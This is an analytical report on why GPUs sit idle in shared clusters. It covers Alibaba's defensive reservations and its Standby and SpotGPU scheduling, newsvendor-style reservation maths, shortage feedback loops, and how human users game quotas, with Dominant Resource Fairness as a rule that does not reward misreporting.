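The share of untouched GPUs was almost the same at Princeton, where the median wait was hours or days, as on Perlmutter, where the average wait was a few minutes. If fear of the queue led many people to hold GPUs without using them, we would expect a larger share at Princeton. This is only weak evidence against large-scale hoarding of untouched GPUs, because the two systems differ in their users, their rules and the counters that the researchers read.

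A better test would follow one cluster over time and check whether the same users leave sessions idle for longer in weeks with longer waits. Users who fear losing a GPU have more reason to hold it when the queue is long, while forgetfulness doesn't depend on the queue. The test would have to account for deadlines, which fill the queue and also give people good reasons to keep a session open.

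## Why GPUs sat idle in Alibaba's cluster of 155,410

Logs alone rarely show why a GPU is idle, but the people who run a cluster can also ask its users. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba or the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used both logs and users' answers to study Alibaba's shared cluster. They presented the study in July 2026 at OSDI, a major computer systems conference. They distinguish idle GPUs that nobody could use from those that users were keeping in reserve, and describe how Alibaba lends out the reserved ones.

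### The cluster and its users

Departments in e-commerce, advertising, logistics, finance and other businesses rent GPUs from the cluster, which opened in 2022. The trace covers 14 million jobs from 81 departments over about six months. By the end, the cluster had 155,410 GPUs on 37,707 machines. Zhang and Liao report that it started with 111,321 GPUs, and their total GPU-hours work out to an average of about 132,000 GPUs.

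Each department has a quota, and its users choose either high priority or the cheaper spot class for each job. The choice depends largely on the kind of work. More than 99% of online services and interactive development sessions run at high priority, as does 94% of training. Offline inference, which processes large batches of data while no customer waits for an answer, is 98.6% spot jobs.

The trace leaves out the pre-training of the largest models, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. That work typically runs on separate clusters with the newest hardware. The study therefore covers the everyday work of a very large company and offers no evidence about who holds idle GPUs in the competition for the biggest training runs. Even so, the largest everyday job used more than 2,000 GPUs at once.

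### Free GPUs that no request could use

Some of the idle capacity was not held by anyone. To measure it, Li and colleagues took eight typical requests and counted the idle GPUs that could not serve each one.

| Request | Share of idle GPUs that could not serve it |
|---|---|
| 1 GPU and 8 CPUs | 5% |
| 1 GPU and 12 CPUs | 6% |
| 4 GPUs and 32 CPUs | 11% |
| 4 GPUs and 48 CPUs | 14% |
| 4 GPUs and 64 CPUs | 16% |
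| 8 GPUs and 64 CPUs | 17% |
| 8 GPUs and 96 CPUs | 22% |
| 8 GPUs and 128 CPUs | 28% |

Some GPUs sat idle because their machines had too few free CPUs. A machine with eight of Nvidia's H20 GPUs may have 192 CPUs. If other programs occupy 140 of them, the remaining 52 are too few for a job that requests 4 GPUs and 64 CPUs, even if four GPUs are free. Other GPUs sat idle because their machines had fewer free GPUs than a job requested. Fractions of a GPU left over from sharing, which earlier research treated as a major problem, hardly mattered because few jobs in this cluster share a GPU.

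The shares in the table may be too low for the larger requests. The counts printed beside them suggest the shares include only idle GPUs that lacked CPUs. Another 3,000 to 6,000 idle GPUs seem to have been on machines with too few free GPUs for requests of four or eight. If so, nearly 40% of idle GPUs could not serve the largest request.

The same counts imply about 30,000 idle GPUs in total. That is far more than the 7% of the cluster that no job of either class held, so the researchers probably also counted GPUs held by spot jobs as idle.

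Users also specify the GPU model for more than 99% of jobs, compared with 6% in the older Alibaba cluster that Weng and colleagues studied. Those jobs can't use a free GPU of another model.

Users with large jobs often also insist that all their GPUs connect to the same access switch, where GPUs exchange results faster, with 27% more bandwidth in Alibaba's test. In this cluster, each switch connects 32 to 64 machines, or roughly 256 to 512 GPUs, all of the same model. Li and colleagues calculated how many 128-GPU jobs the free capacity could hold with and without the single-switch requirement. Enough A100s were free for eight such jobs, but none would fit under a single switch. For H20s, the requirement reduced the number from 32 to 17, and for 256-GPU jobs, from 15 to 4.

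This kind of stranding depends partly on users' preferences. More than a thousand A100s were free, and a user willing to accept slower communication could have had 128 of them. Waiting for GPUs on one switch may be worthwhile for a job whose GPUs exchange results after every step, but it could bring little benefit if they mostly work independently.

Alibaba recovers some stranded GPUs by moving running jobs closer together. Emptying one machine can take a chain of moves, in which a job can move to a second machine only after another job has left it for a third. The program that plans these moves starts the new copy of a job before it stops the old one, so that services stay up. It cannot move the 40% of tasks that are labeled "locked" because they are critical to the business. In a replay of two months of jobs, the program cut the number of partly occupied machines by 20.2%.

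### GPUs held for peaks and failures

Li and colleagues call the other main cause of idleness "defensive reservation". Users request more GPUs than they currently need so they can handle the daily peak in traffic, replace a service that fails, or get through a special event such as a big sale.

This explanation comes from discussions with users, not from the logs. The study doesn't report how many users took part, how the researchers chose them, or how many of the idle GPUs each of the three reasons accounts for. The logs are consistent with the explanation, since demand for training and online services is much higher by day than late at night. But they would fit equally well if users had set a generous number once and never revisited it. When the operator asks users about idle GPUs, they also have a reason to mention safety rather than neglect.

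*GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 10,365 Alibaba GPUs in 2024, where one organization's demand varied between 67 and 90 GPUs over a daily cycle. If that organization held 90 GPUs around the clock to cover its peak, up to 23 would be idle when demand was lowest.

Duan and colleagues also use the phrase "GPU hoarding", but they mean long-running jobs, mostly for language models, that keep their GPUs for days and slow turnover for everyone else. These jobs may be using their GPUs fully the whole time. One task in a hundred ran for more than 19.8 days.

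### How Standby lends out a reserved GPU

A user who reserves a GPU for the daytime peak doesn't need it overnight, but does need to be sure of getting it back by morning. Alibaba's "Standby" scheme comes close to the return test in practice.

1. The holder labels a high-priority job as Standby for a chosen period and receives a rebate.
2. The system stops sending customers' requests to the job and replaces its main program with a command that only sleeps. This frees the GPUs and CPUs. The job's software package stays on the machine.
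3. The scheduler puts a spot job on the free GPUs.
4. When the holder's job has to resume, the system tells the spot job to stop. The spot job has up to 60 seconds to save its work, and the system then ends it by force if necessary, which happens in fewer than 5% of evictions.
5. The system starts the holder's original program again.

The average of 13 seconds covers only the eviction of the spot job, and 95% of evictions take no more than 48 seconds. The holder probably waits longer for a working service. Keeping the software package in place avoids having to find a machine and download the package again, but the main program has stopped, so a large model would presumably have to be reloaded into GPU memory before the service could answer requests. Li and colleagues do not report how long that takes. A few extra minutes hardly matter for a service that resumes at a planned hour, but avoiding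 them might be the main reason to reserve GPUs for a failover copy.

Standby is one part of a larger system, SpotGPU. Its other part is a scheduler that places spot jobs on any free GPU and decides which of them to evict when a new high-priority job needs room. It estimates the work that each eviction would destroy:

GPUs the spot job uses × time since it last saved a checkpoint

Evicting an 8-GPU job that saved its work 30 minutes ago would lose 4 GPU-hours of work, while evicting one that saved 3 minutes ago would lose only 0.4, so the scheduler evicts the second job first. Compared with a simpler scheduler that evicted randomly chosen jobs, it reduced the completion time of spot jobs by 24% without slowing high-priority jobs.

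Spot jobs used 90% of the GPU-hours that holders released through Standby. Releases peaked around midnight at about 10,000 GPU-hours. If the study's graph shows hourly totals, as its scale suggests, about 10,000 GPUs were on Standby then, roughly a tenth of those that high-priority jobs held. The holders of the rest either needed them at midnight or preferred to keep them. The study doesn't give the size of the rebate, so it is hard to judge how many more GPUs a larger one would have freed.

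### How much of the gain came from holders

High-priority jobs held 68% of the cluster's GPUs on average. With spot jobs included, 93% were allocated. The difference of 25 percentage points is about 38,850 GPUs at the cluster's final size, or 33,000 at its average size.

An independent analysis of the same trace supports the 93%. Meiyi Li's *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), which estimates how much electricity the cluster could save at short notice, reports that jobs held 251.88 million GPU-hours in the last 75 days. That is 90% of capacity if all 155,410 GPUs were in place for the whole period, and more if some were added later. Zhang and Liao put demand at 43.4% of supply over the whole trace, but the job table they use seems to be incomplete for roughly the first 108 days.

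Li and colleagues credit SpotGPU with the rise from 68% to 93%, and they present it as a way to reclaim what users reserve but don't use. But most of the 33,000-GPU gain must have come from elsewhere, because spot jobs also run on GPUs that no high-priority job has claimed. Even at the midnight peak, spot jobs took over about 9,000 Standby GPUs, or about a quarter of the total gain.

The average share was smaller still. Meiyi Li attributes 0.39% of the power that jobs used, or about 0.11 megawatts, to jobs on Standby, counting their GPUs at idle power. The GPUs of low-priority (spot) jobs would draw 2.44 megawatts at idle power. If the two sets of GPUs have similar power ratings, there were about 5 GPUs on Standby for every 100 that ran spot jobs.

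That figure may be too low, because no Standby jobs appear in the trace before day 109, and Alibaba may only have started recording them then. Counting only the days from then on raises the ratio to about 11 in 100. A more exact ratio can't be calculated from the public data, because the field that should distinguish Standby from normal running is "Unknown" for almost every active job.

A breakdown by GPU type shows where much of the unclaimed capacity was. The last column multiplies each type's share of the cluster by its increase in allocation. XPU-A, XPU-B and so on are the study's code names for chips from suppliers other than Nvidia.

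| GPU type | Share of cluster | High-priority jobs alone | With spot jobs | Part of the 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPU-A | 20.0% | 43% | 90% | 9.4 |
| XPU-E | 29.0% | 76% | 95% | 5.5 |
| H20 | 16.9% | 77% | 95% | 3.0 |
| L20 | 11.9% | 79% | 97% | 2.1 |
| A10 | 6.2% | 87% | 97% | 0.6 |
| Seven other types | 16.0% | 55–78% | 81–99% | about 4 |

More than a third of the gain came from XPU-A, a chip that most high-priority users did not want. Its specifications were better than the H20's, but at first it ran generative models at only 80% of the H20's speed because the standard software did not suit it. Alibaba's engineers then rewrote key parts of that software, which raised high-priority requests for XPU-A to 2.5 times their earlier level. A discount attracted spot jobs to the unpopular chips. Fear of losing GPUs had little to do with this part of the idleness.

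Alibaba's earlier spot system also suggests that a cluster can fill many GPUs without requiring holders to release any. The system in *GFS* forecasts how many GPUs each organization's high-priority jobs will need over the next few hours, sets aside a cautious estimate, and offers the rest to spot jobs. Duan and colleagues describe nothing like Standby, yet they report that allocation rose between January and October 2024 by 6.94% for A10s and 22.79% for A800s. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because demand for GPUs may have grown over the same months. The paper also gives two different allocation rates for A10s in October 2024, 84.59% where it describes the problem and 98.68% where it describes the result.

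The 25 points come from comparing two classes of job over the same period, not the cluster before and after a change. If Alibaba had abolished spot jobs, some of their users would have paid for high priority instead, so fewer than 33,000 GPUs would have stood idle. A GPU also counted as "unclaimed" whenever no high-priority job was on it, even though a department with unused quota may have counted on being able to claim it. The published descriptions of the trace don't include the departments' quotas, so outsiders can't tell how much of the spare capacity was already promised.

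The waiting times don't show how much the idle reservations hurt other departments. The median job waited one second for its GPUs, and 90% of high-priority tasks waited no more than 101 seconds. High-priority jobs can evict spot jobs, so they would start quickly even in a crowded cluster. A department that has used up its quota cannot submit further requests, so the waiting times don't include its unmet demand.

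### 93% assigned, 6% busy

Many of the spot jobs behind the 93% never became ready to run. In a sample of two million records from the trace, Zhang and Liao found that such jobs accounted for 56% of low-priority records, while more than 90% of training jobs did become ready. These are again shares of records, and many of the failures may have been brief. Even so, some of the 25 points went to jobs that produced nothing, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they equate the higher allocation ratio with productive use.

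Online services show the gap most clearly. Almost all of them run at high priority, so they count fully toward the 68%, yet their median use was 30% for GPU memory and 6% for processing units. The 6% is a median for online services alone, and training jobs use their GPUs much more heavily, so multiplying 93% by 6% to get 5.6% would not give the utilization of the whole cluster.

The figure also varies widely between services. The median for Alibaba's Qwen language models was 26%, which was 2.7 times the median for models that predict which links customers will click and 9.6 times the median for BERT, an older language model.

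Standby cannot recover this capacity because it makes whole GPUs available to other programs only while a service sleeps, and a service that receives a few requests every second cannot sleep. To use the remaining processing units, Alibaba would have to run a second program on the same GPU, which would bring back the isolation problem described earlier.

Sharing CPUs already causes slowdowns of this kind. Alibaba runs jobs that need no GPU on the spare CPUs of its GPU machines. On 80% of the machines, those jobs now use more CPUs than the GPU jobs do, and the median use of processing units in training is 10% lower there than on the rest.

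## Holding spare capacity as insurance against shortage

Alibaba's users said they reserved idle GPUs for traffic peaks, failures and big sales. Even a team that is neither careless nor greedy may do this. If a shortage would do the team serious harm and holding spare GPUs is little burden, it does best to reserve more than it usually needs, even when this hurts others in the organization.

### Overbuying at Google

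The classic statement of this idea is in the 2015 paper on Borg. Google's teams bought quota for months at a time. Although Google urged them to buy no more than they needed, Verma and colleagues write that "many users overbuy because it insulates them against future shortages". The teams wanted enough quota for when their applications had more users. Google sold only as much production quota as its machines could support, so a team that waited until then might have found none for sale.

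Charging for quota did not by itself stop teams at Google from overbuying it. Verma and colleagues do not report how many teams overbought or by how much, and they describe quotas for CPUs, memory and disk, not GPUs. Unused production quota did not necessarily leave machines idle, because Google oversold low-priority quota and other jobs could run on the unused capacity. But Google tied quota closely to physical capacity planning, so overbuying could have led it to overestimate how many machines it needed.

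### The argument and where it can fail

Holding spare GPUs as insurance makes sense for a team if running short hurts it, other people bear most of the cost of idle GPUs, and GPUs it releases take a long time to get back. Each condition holds in only some organizations.

Running short of capacity can hurt users, and some will pay to avoid that risk. In The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), the chief scientist of the startup Goodfire says that researchers who stay out of the big training runs get no accelerators. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes auctions for machine time on two shared research testbeds. Some users could not or would not accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the designers let them buy immediately at a higher price.

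Much work can wait. Alibaba's users, for example, run nearly all offline inference as spot jobs. A shortage delays such work by a few hours, so insurance against it is worth little. But a single online service or deadline can justify a reserve, provided the reserve is no larger than that work requires.

Teams may also overestimate the risk of a shortage. Debo Ray, founder of the cloud infrastructure company DevZero, says in TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* that teams overprovision after one bad outage and never revisit the decision. Ray describes clusters where 31 copies of a program sat idle for 22 hours a day. The copies may have been insurance for the two busy hours, but a team that knew when those hours came could have started them on a timer.

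The premise that other people bear the cost of idle GPUs seems false in the cloud, where customers pay for their own idle reservations. But the customer is usually a company, and Ray points out that the team that sets the resource requests often isn't the team that pays the bill. Google's teams overbought quota even though they had to pay for it. The argument can therefore hold without this premise, which mainly affects the size of the reserve.

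How quickly holders can get released GPUs back varies most from cluster to cluster. Princeton's users typically waited two days for several GPUs, and *Plenty of Room in the Middle* reports that at the worst times even single-GPU jobs waited several days. At Alibaba, spot jobs give up their GPUs within a minute when the holder needs them back, and holders there did release GPUs, as the argument implies. A team that gives up its quota, or shares a cluster where every job runs to its end, has no assurance of getting GPUs back that quickly.

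Even where all three premises are true, a team may have a cheaper option than holding idle GPUs. Some cloud customers can instead book GPUs in advance for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*. Reservations don't always lower utilization. After the National Research Platform, a research cluster with more than 1,400 GPUs, introduced reservations for its A100s, average GPU utilization across the cluster rose from 21.49% to 31.37%, according to *The National Research Platform* (2025). Growing demand for high-end GPUs may account for part of the rise. But a reservation that guarantees GPUs for the days when a researcher needs them may also remove the reason to hold them on other days.

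### How much a team should reserve

A team can work out a sensible reserve using the newsvendor problem, a standard business school exercise. A newsvendor decides in the morning how many papers to buy, without knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and buying too few means losing sales. A team that must fix its quota months ahead is in a similar position, because unused GPU-hours can't be stored.

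Let *q* be the number of GPUs that the team reserves, and *F*(*q*) the probability that it needs *q* or fewer at a given moment. Let *u* be the cost to the team of each GPU-hour that it needs and doesn't have, and *o* the cost to the team of each GPU-hour that it reserves and doesn't use. Suppose the team adds GPUs to its reservation one at a time. The latest one is idle with probability *F*(*q*), which costs *o*. The team needs it with probability 1 − *F*(*q*), which saves *u*. Adding GPUs is worthwhile as long as

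*u* × (1 − *F*(*q*)) > *o* × *F*(*q*)

The best reservation is the one at which the two sides are equal:

*F*(*q*) = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the same rule to a shop that buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and marks down leftovers to $40. The shop loses $25 in profit on each sale it misses and $15 on each leftover ornament, so it should order enough to meet demand with a probability of at least 25/(25 + 15), or 62.5%. Six ornaments are enough with a probability of 45% and seven with a probability of 75%, so the shop should order seven.

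For a GPU example, suppose a team's demand follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 60 GPUs and a standard deviation of 20. The team then needs between 40 and 80 GPUs about two-thirds of the time. If a missing GPU-hour costs it 19 times as much as an idle one, then *u* = 19*o* and *F*(*q*) = 19/20, or 95%. On a bell curve, that point is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean:

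*q* = 60 + 1.645 × 20 ≈ 93

On average, about 33 of the 93 GPUs (36%) are idle. Reserving 93 is cheapest for the team even though it pays in full for the idle GPUs, and the team still runs short 5% of the time.

Now suppose the team bears only a tenth of the idle cost and others bear the rest. A missing GPU-hour then costs the team 190 times as much as an idle one, so *F*(*q*) = 190/191, or about 99.5%. The best reservation for the team rises to about 111 GPUs, of which 46% are idle on average. The team hardly ever uses the additional 18 GPUs, but they reduce its average shortfall from 0.42 of a GPU to 0.03. This saves the team 7.3*o* an hour, where *o* is the full cost of an idle GPU-hour. The additional idle time costs the organization 17.9*o* an hour, more than twice as much.

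If the organization charged this team the full cost, the team would give up those 18 GPUs and keep the other 33 idle. About two-thirds of the idle capacity in the example is ordinary protection against uncertain demand. The split depends on *u*, which few teams know precisely. In laboratory experiments on the newsvendor problem, people also tend to choose a quantity closer to average demand than the formula gives, which here would mean fewer than 93 GPUs.

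Teams can protect themselves against shortage with fewer GPUs if they share a reserve. Ten teams like this one, reserving separately, would hold 929 GPUs in total. If their needs varied independently and they shared one reserve, 704 GPUs would give the group the same 95% protection, with 15% idle. Researchers at Google Brain, a lab that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, did something similar on a small scale when some of them pooled the credits each received for buying chips, according to The Star. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of GPUs needed if every team's demand peaks at once, as it might before a conference deadline.

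### When to release idle GPUs

A team with idle GPUs on a Friday evening faces a smaller decision than the one about its quota. Let *h* be what the team pays to hold one GPU for an hour, and *W* what it would lose by waiting in the queue to get its GPUs back. As in the cost test for hoarding, *n* is the number of GPUs, *t* the number of hours and *p* the probability that the team will need them. Keeping the GPUs is cheaper for the team when

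*h* × *n* × *t* < *p* × *W*

The cost test replaces *h* with the value of a GPU-hour to people in the queue, so the two calculations can give different answers.

Suppose the team has eight idle GPUs from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning. That is 63 hours, or 504 GPU-hours, which cost $1,512 at an assumed price of $3 each. Assume also a 30% chance that the team will need all eight GPUs on Monday, and a cost of $2,000 for each day of delay. If the wait for eight GPUs is two days, as it typically was for multi-GPU jobs at Princeton, releasing them has an expected cost of 0.3 × $4,000, or $1,200. If the wait is two hours, the expected cost is about $50.

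| What the team pays per GPU-hour | Cost of holding over the weekend | Best choice if the wait is two days | Best choice if the wait is two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $1,512 | Release | Release |
| $0.30 | $151 | Keep | Release |
| Nothing | $0 | Keep | Keep |

If people in the queue also value a GPU-hour at $3, they lose $1,512 when the team keeps its GPUs, which is more than the $1,200 that the protection is worth. A team that pays the full price will release the GPUs, which is best for everybody, but one that pays a tenth of it will keep them, which counts as hoarding under the cost test. If the GPUs are free, even a tiny chance of needing them is a reason to keep them, however short the queue.

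Releasing GPUs for the weekend should carry little risk if few people are waiting for them, because they may well be free on Monday. The exception is a cluster where somebody can start a week-long job on Saturday.

A fast return matters even more for a service that receives requests in bursts. *ModelLess* (2026) reports a replay in which a service released its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request and took five seconds to recover when the next one arrived. This freed 47.8% of the GPU time in an ordinary week. Half of the gaps between requests lasted about a minute or less, but 59% of the freed time came from gaps of more than an hour. Each GPU had to recover about 99 times a day, which took roughly eight minutes in total. If owners had to wait two hours to get a GPU back, hardly any of these releases would make sense. The replay ignored the services' limits on response time, and some services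 could not tolerate even a five-second delay.

### How shortage can feed itself

The cost of waiting, *W*, depends on the length of the queue, which depends partly on how many idle GPUs other teams are holding. Longer waits make holding more valuable, so more teams hold on to their GPUs, fewer come free, and waits get longer still.

Suppose that ten teams like the one in the reservation example share a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. Anyone without a reservation, and any team that needs more than it reserved, has to use the unreserved GPUs. As waits for these lengthen, running short does more harm, so each team raises its reservation.

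| Cost of a missing GPU-hour, as a multiple of an idle one | Reservation per team | Ten teams together | GPUs remaining for everyone else | Average idle GPUs within the reservations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 86 | 856 | 144 | 266 |
| 19 | 93 | 929 | 71 | 333 |
| 39 | 99 | 992 | 8 | 394 |
| 99 | 107 | 1,065, more than exist | None | – |

The teams need 600 GPUs on average in every row, so the common pool empties without any growth in real demand. The loop can stop before the pool is empty. Each doubling of the cost adds fewer GPUs than the one before, and reservations will level off if waits grow slowly as the pool shrinks. But waits usually rise steeply once little free capacity is left, so a nearly full cluster is at greater risk.

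Over time, new supply can end the loop or prolong it. In TechNewsWorld's article, the founder of the networking company Luxcore argues that idle holdings make demand look larger than it is, which leads to overbuilding and more defensive buying. Overbuilding should eventually end the shortage, but the organization will have paid for GPUs it needed only because teams were holding others idle.

Supply chains have a similar problem. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) models several retailers that order from one manufacturer. If orders exceed supply, each retailer gets a share in proportion to its order. The paper proves that a rational retailer then orders more than the newsvendor formula recommends. A retailer whose sales rise may also guess that other retailers' sales are rising, expect a shortage and increase its order again. This can happen even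 if the shortage is imagined. Free returns encourage over-ordering because retailers can send back the surplus, and free GPU quota encourages excessive requests in the same way.

The best field evidence comes from grocery stores. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 1,370 days of data from 73 large stores of a Chinese supermarket chain that ordered from one warehouse in Shanghai. When the warehouse's stock of an item was in its lowest tenth, the warehouse filled only 36% of orders, compared with 95% at other times. The probability that a store would order the item on a given day also rose at such times, from 9.6% to 12.8%, although ordering less often would have helped the other stores. This pattern held in 60 of the 61 stores with enough data.

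A surge in customer demand could also empty the warehouse and make stores order more. Bray and colleagues therefore controlled for each store's stock, prices, and sales before, during, and after the day of the order, and the pattern remained. It was stronger for goods that the warehouse rationed more heavily. Managers of two stores confirmed in interviews that their staff ordered early when the warehouse ran low. They considered it negligent not to watch the warehouse's stock, and didn't see ordering early as antisocial.

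These stores wanted the two weeks' supply they ordered, and they wanted it before the shelves were bare. The retailers in the model of Lee and colleagues instead ask for more than they want and hope to end up with the right amount. The supermarket's warehouse filled orders first come, first served, so a store that exaggerated would have received goods it didn't want. A GPU queue that works the same way gives users no reason to exaggerate how many GPUs they want to hold, but it does not stop them from taking GPUs early.

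Bray and colleagues compare the result to a run on a bank. In their model, each store keeps little stock as long as the warehouse has plenty. If ten stores each want three more units as protection, they wait until the warehouse is down to 30 units, then all order at once and empty it. The run raises every store's expected costs, but no store can do better by holding back while the others order.

Publishing more information may not prevent a run. Lee and colleagues recommend that suppliers share their stock figures so that buyers don't react to imagined shortages. But the supermarket's staff used the warehouse stock figures on their ordering screen to decide when to stockpile. A public display of free GPUs might also set off a rush in a busy week, even if it calms users in an ordinary one.

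Holding idle GPUs is more wasteful than stockpiling groceries. A store that stockpiles detergent sells it later, so ordering early mostly changes when it buys, but an idle GPU-hour is lost for good. GPUs are easier to give back, though. A team can return one to the pool in seconds, while a store rarely sends detergent back to the warehouse.

### Testing the loop on a GPU cluster

According to TechNewsWorld, the cloud automation company Cast AI claims that GPU hoarding worsens scarcity and drives up prices. The claim is plausible, but Cast AI sells software for cutting such waste, and low utilization cannot show that one holder's idle GPUs made another user wait longer. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether hoarding worsens scarcity on a GPU cluster.

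A test would have to show that longer waits make teams hold more idle GPUs and that the extra idle GPUs lengthen the waits. A deadline can raise both waits and holding at once, so an operator could learn most from an accident that changes supply but not demand, such as a power failure that shuts down a tenth of the machines. If teams then keep idle GPUs for longer than before, and return to their previous behavior when the queue shortens, waiting times affect holding.

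An experiment could test whether long waits lead teams to hold idle GPUs. The operator could choose half of the teams at random and take back any GPU they leave idle for an hour, which should shorten the queue for everybody. If long waits do cause hoarding, the remaining teams should also start to release GPUs sooner, although no rule requires them to. If their waits fall but their behavior doesn't change, they were probably holding GPUs for some other reason.

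Some of the cluster traces are evidence against a loop in which long waits lead users to hoard GPUs and hoarding lengthens the waits. Alibaba's users kept large reserves even though they seldom waited long, so fear of the queue can't fully explain their reserves. Scattered GPUs on Microsoft's Philly cluster and fixed quotas in *DeepShare* made people wait even when nobody had chosen to hold GPUs. The few GPUs that Princeton's users held but never used probably don't explain a two-day wait, although on a nearly full cluster even a little extra capacity could shorten the queue noticeably.

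## How users game quotas and utilization rules

Some users get more capacity, or keep capacity they would otherwise lose, by misrepresenting what they need or do. They may misstate a job's needs, move work to a part of the cluster with a looser quota, or make idle machines look busy. A rule that prevents one of these tactics may not stop the others, and some do more harm than others. A team that holds spare quota as insurance against a shortage is different because it deceives nobody.

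### Disguised work and busy loops

*Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a cloud provider whose customers processed large data sets in two phases. Many map tasks each process a piece of the data, then reduce tasks combine the results. The provider set separate quotas for map slots and reduce slots, which are fixed slices of a machine. Some users found the map quota low, so they ran their map work in reduce slots.

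These users did real work, and they may have been honest about how much capacity it needed. They only got around the provider's division of its machines. Ghodsi and colleagues do not report whether other customers were waiting for the reduce slots. If they were, the users took capacity ahead of them, but if the slots would otherwise have been empty, the users only used idle capacity, and the provider's mistake was to fix the division in advance. Separate quotas for each GPU model, like those on the Kant clusters, could give users the same incentive.

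The talk also describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy above a certain level, such as 80%. Some users faked use by adding busy loops, code that keeps a processor running without computing anything useful.

Suppose a team has a utilization target of 80% but only enough work to keep its 100 machines 50% busy. To meet the target honestly, it has to return 38 machines and run the same work on the other 62. But it can also reach 80% and keep all 100 by adding busy loops equal to the full output of 30 machines. The target also penalizes the team for making its code more efficient. If its program becomes twice as fast, honest utilization of the 100 machines drops to 25%, and the team qualifies for only 31.

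Both cases are anecdotes that the talk covers in a few lines each, with no company name, date or number of users. A later lecture, *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters* by Stoica and Ghodsi (2018), repeats them, but both lecturers also worked on the original talk, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Requests that are too large or too small

Researchers can easily find overstated requests in a trace, but these are weak evidence of dishonesty. *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling*, which includes data from a cluster of 2,200 machines at Yahoo, gives several innocent reasons for them. A task's resource use varies over time and with the data it receives, and users have to request enough for the peak. Many users also create jobs with software that makes this easier but hides what the job will do, so they accept the default request or guess high. Weng and colleagues found a twelvefold gap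 between requested and used GPU capacity at Alibaba, which could have the same causes.

Users can also gain by asking for too little. At Google, 20% of non-production tasks requested less than a tenth of a CPU core. According to Verma and colleagues, users request little CPU for batch jobs so that the scheduler can place them easily, hoping the jobs can then run on capacity that other tasks leave unused. A task that asks for a tenth of a core fits on almost any machine, and if two cores there are idle, it may be able to use both.

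Under-requesting works only if a task can use more than it requested. This is often possible with CPUs, but a scheduler that allocates whole GPUs does not let a job that requested one GPU use a second. Under-requesting is also risky because the task slows down when its neighbors need their CPUs. Verma and colleagues found that packing machines tightly was particularly bad for jobs that under-requested.

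The researchers measured the 20% from requests and offered the motive as an explanation. Some of the tasks may really have needed less than a tenth of a core. The paper does not report how much CPU time the tasks used, which would help distinguish small tasks from those with understated requests.

### A rule under which lying does not pay

Ghodsi and colleagues looked for a way to share a cluster that gives users no reason to lie about their needs. Max-min fairness already does this for a single resource. Each user gets an equal share, and if one wants less, the others divide the remainder equally. If three users share a cluster and one wants only 20% of it, the other two get 40% each.

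Max-min fairness is strategy-proof. In symbols, a rule has this property if, whatever the other users report,

min(need, amount received after an honest report) ≥ min(need, amount received after a false report)

The user who needs 20% of the cluster could claim to need a third and would receive it, but would have no use for the extra 13 percentage points.

Most jobs need several resources in different proportions, which makes an equal share harder to define. The 2011 paper *Dominant Resource Fairness* (DRF), by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, proposes comparing users by their dominant shares. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction the user holds of any one resource in the cluster, and that resource is the user's dominant resource. The scheduler always launches the next task for the user with the smallest dominant share.

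In the standard example, two users share 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is the CPU. Each user has enough tasks to fill the cluster. If B goes first, the scheduler proceeds as follows.

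| Next task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1/3 | 6 | 17 GB |
| A | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 13 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1 | 8 GB |
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4 GB |

A ends up with three tasks and B with two, and each has two-thirds of its dominant resource.

Suppose B claims to need 4 CPUs per task. B's first task then raises its dominant share to 4/9, so the scheduler gives A two tasks before B's turn comes again. Only 3 CPUs are left, too few for B's exaggerated request, so B runs one task instead of two. If B instead claims 3 GB of memory per task, it still gets two tasks, along with 4 GB it cannot use. If it claims 6 GB, its second task no longer fits.

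Other sensible rules fail this test. Economists might give A and B equal budgets and let a market set the prices. With honest reports, B would get 55% of the CPUs. If B claimed to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, memory would become more expensive and CPUs cheaper, and B's share would rise to 60%. Users can also easily fool a scheduler that only maximizes utilization. Suppose two users share a cluster with 100 CPUs and 100 GB, and both need 1 CPU and 2 GB per task. If one claims to need 2 CPUs and 2 GB, that user's tasks seem to fill the machines more evenly, so the scheduler gives them priority.

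Protection against lying can leave resources idle. If both users were honest, the market would use all 18 GB of memory, whereas DRF leaves 4 GB unused.

DRF also removes the reward for busy loops, which got users more machines under the search company's target. Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that a scheduler could measure what users consume instead of relying on what they report. The dominant share of a user who burns CPU time would then rise faster, and that user would get fewer tasks.

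### What the proof leaves out

The proof that DRF is strategy-proof assumes that users need resources in fixed proportions and that anything beyond their needs is worthless to them. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, by Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, also starts from fixed proportions. A team that holds GPUs against a future shortage does not fit this description, because it values GPUs it is not using. The proof also does not cover the under-requesting at Google, because it assumes that a task cannot use more than it requests.

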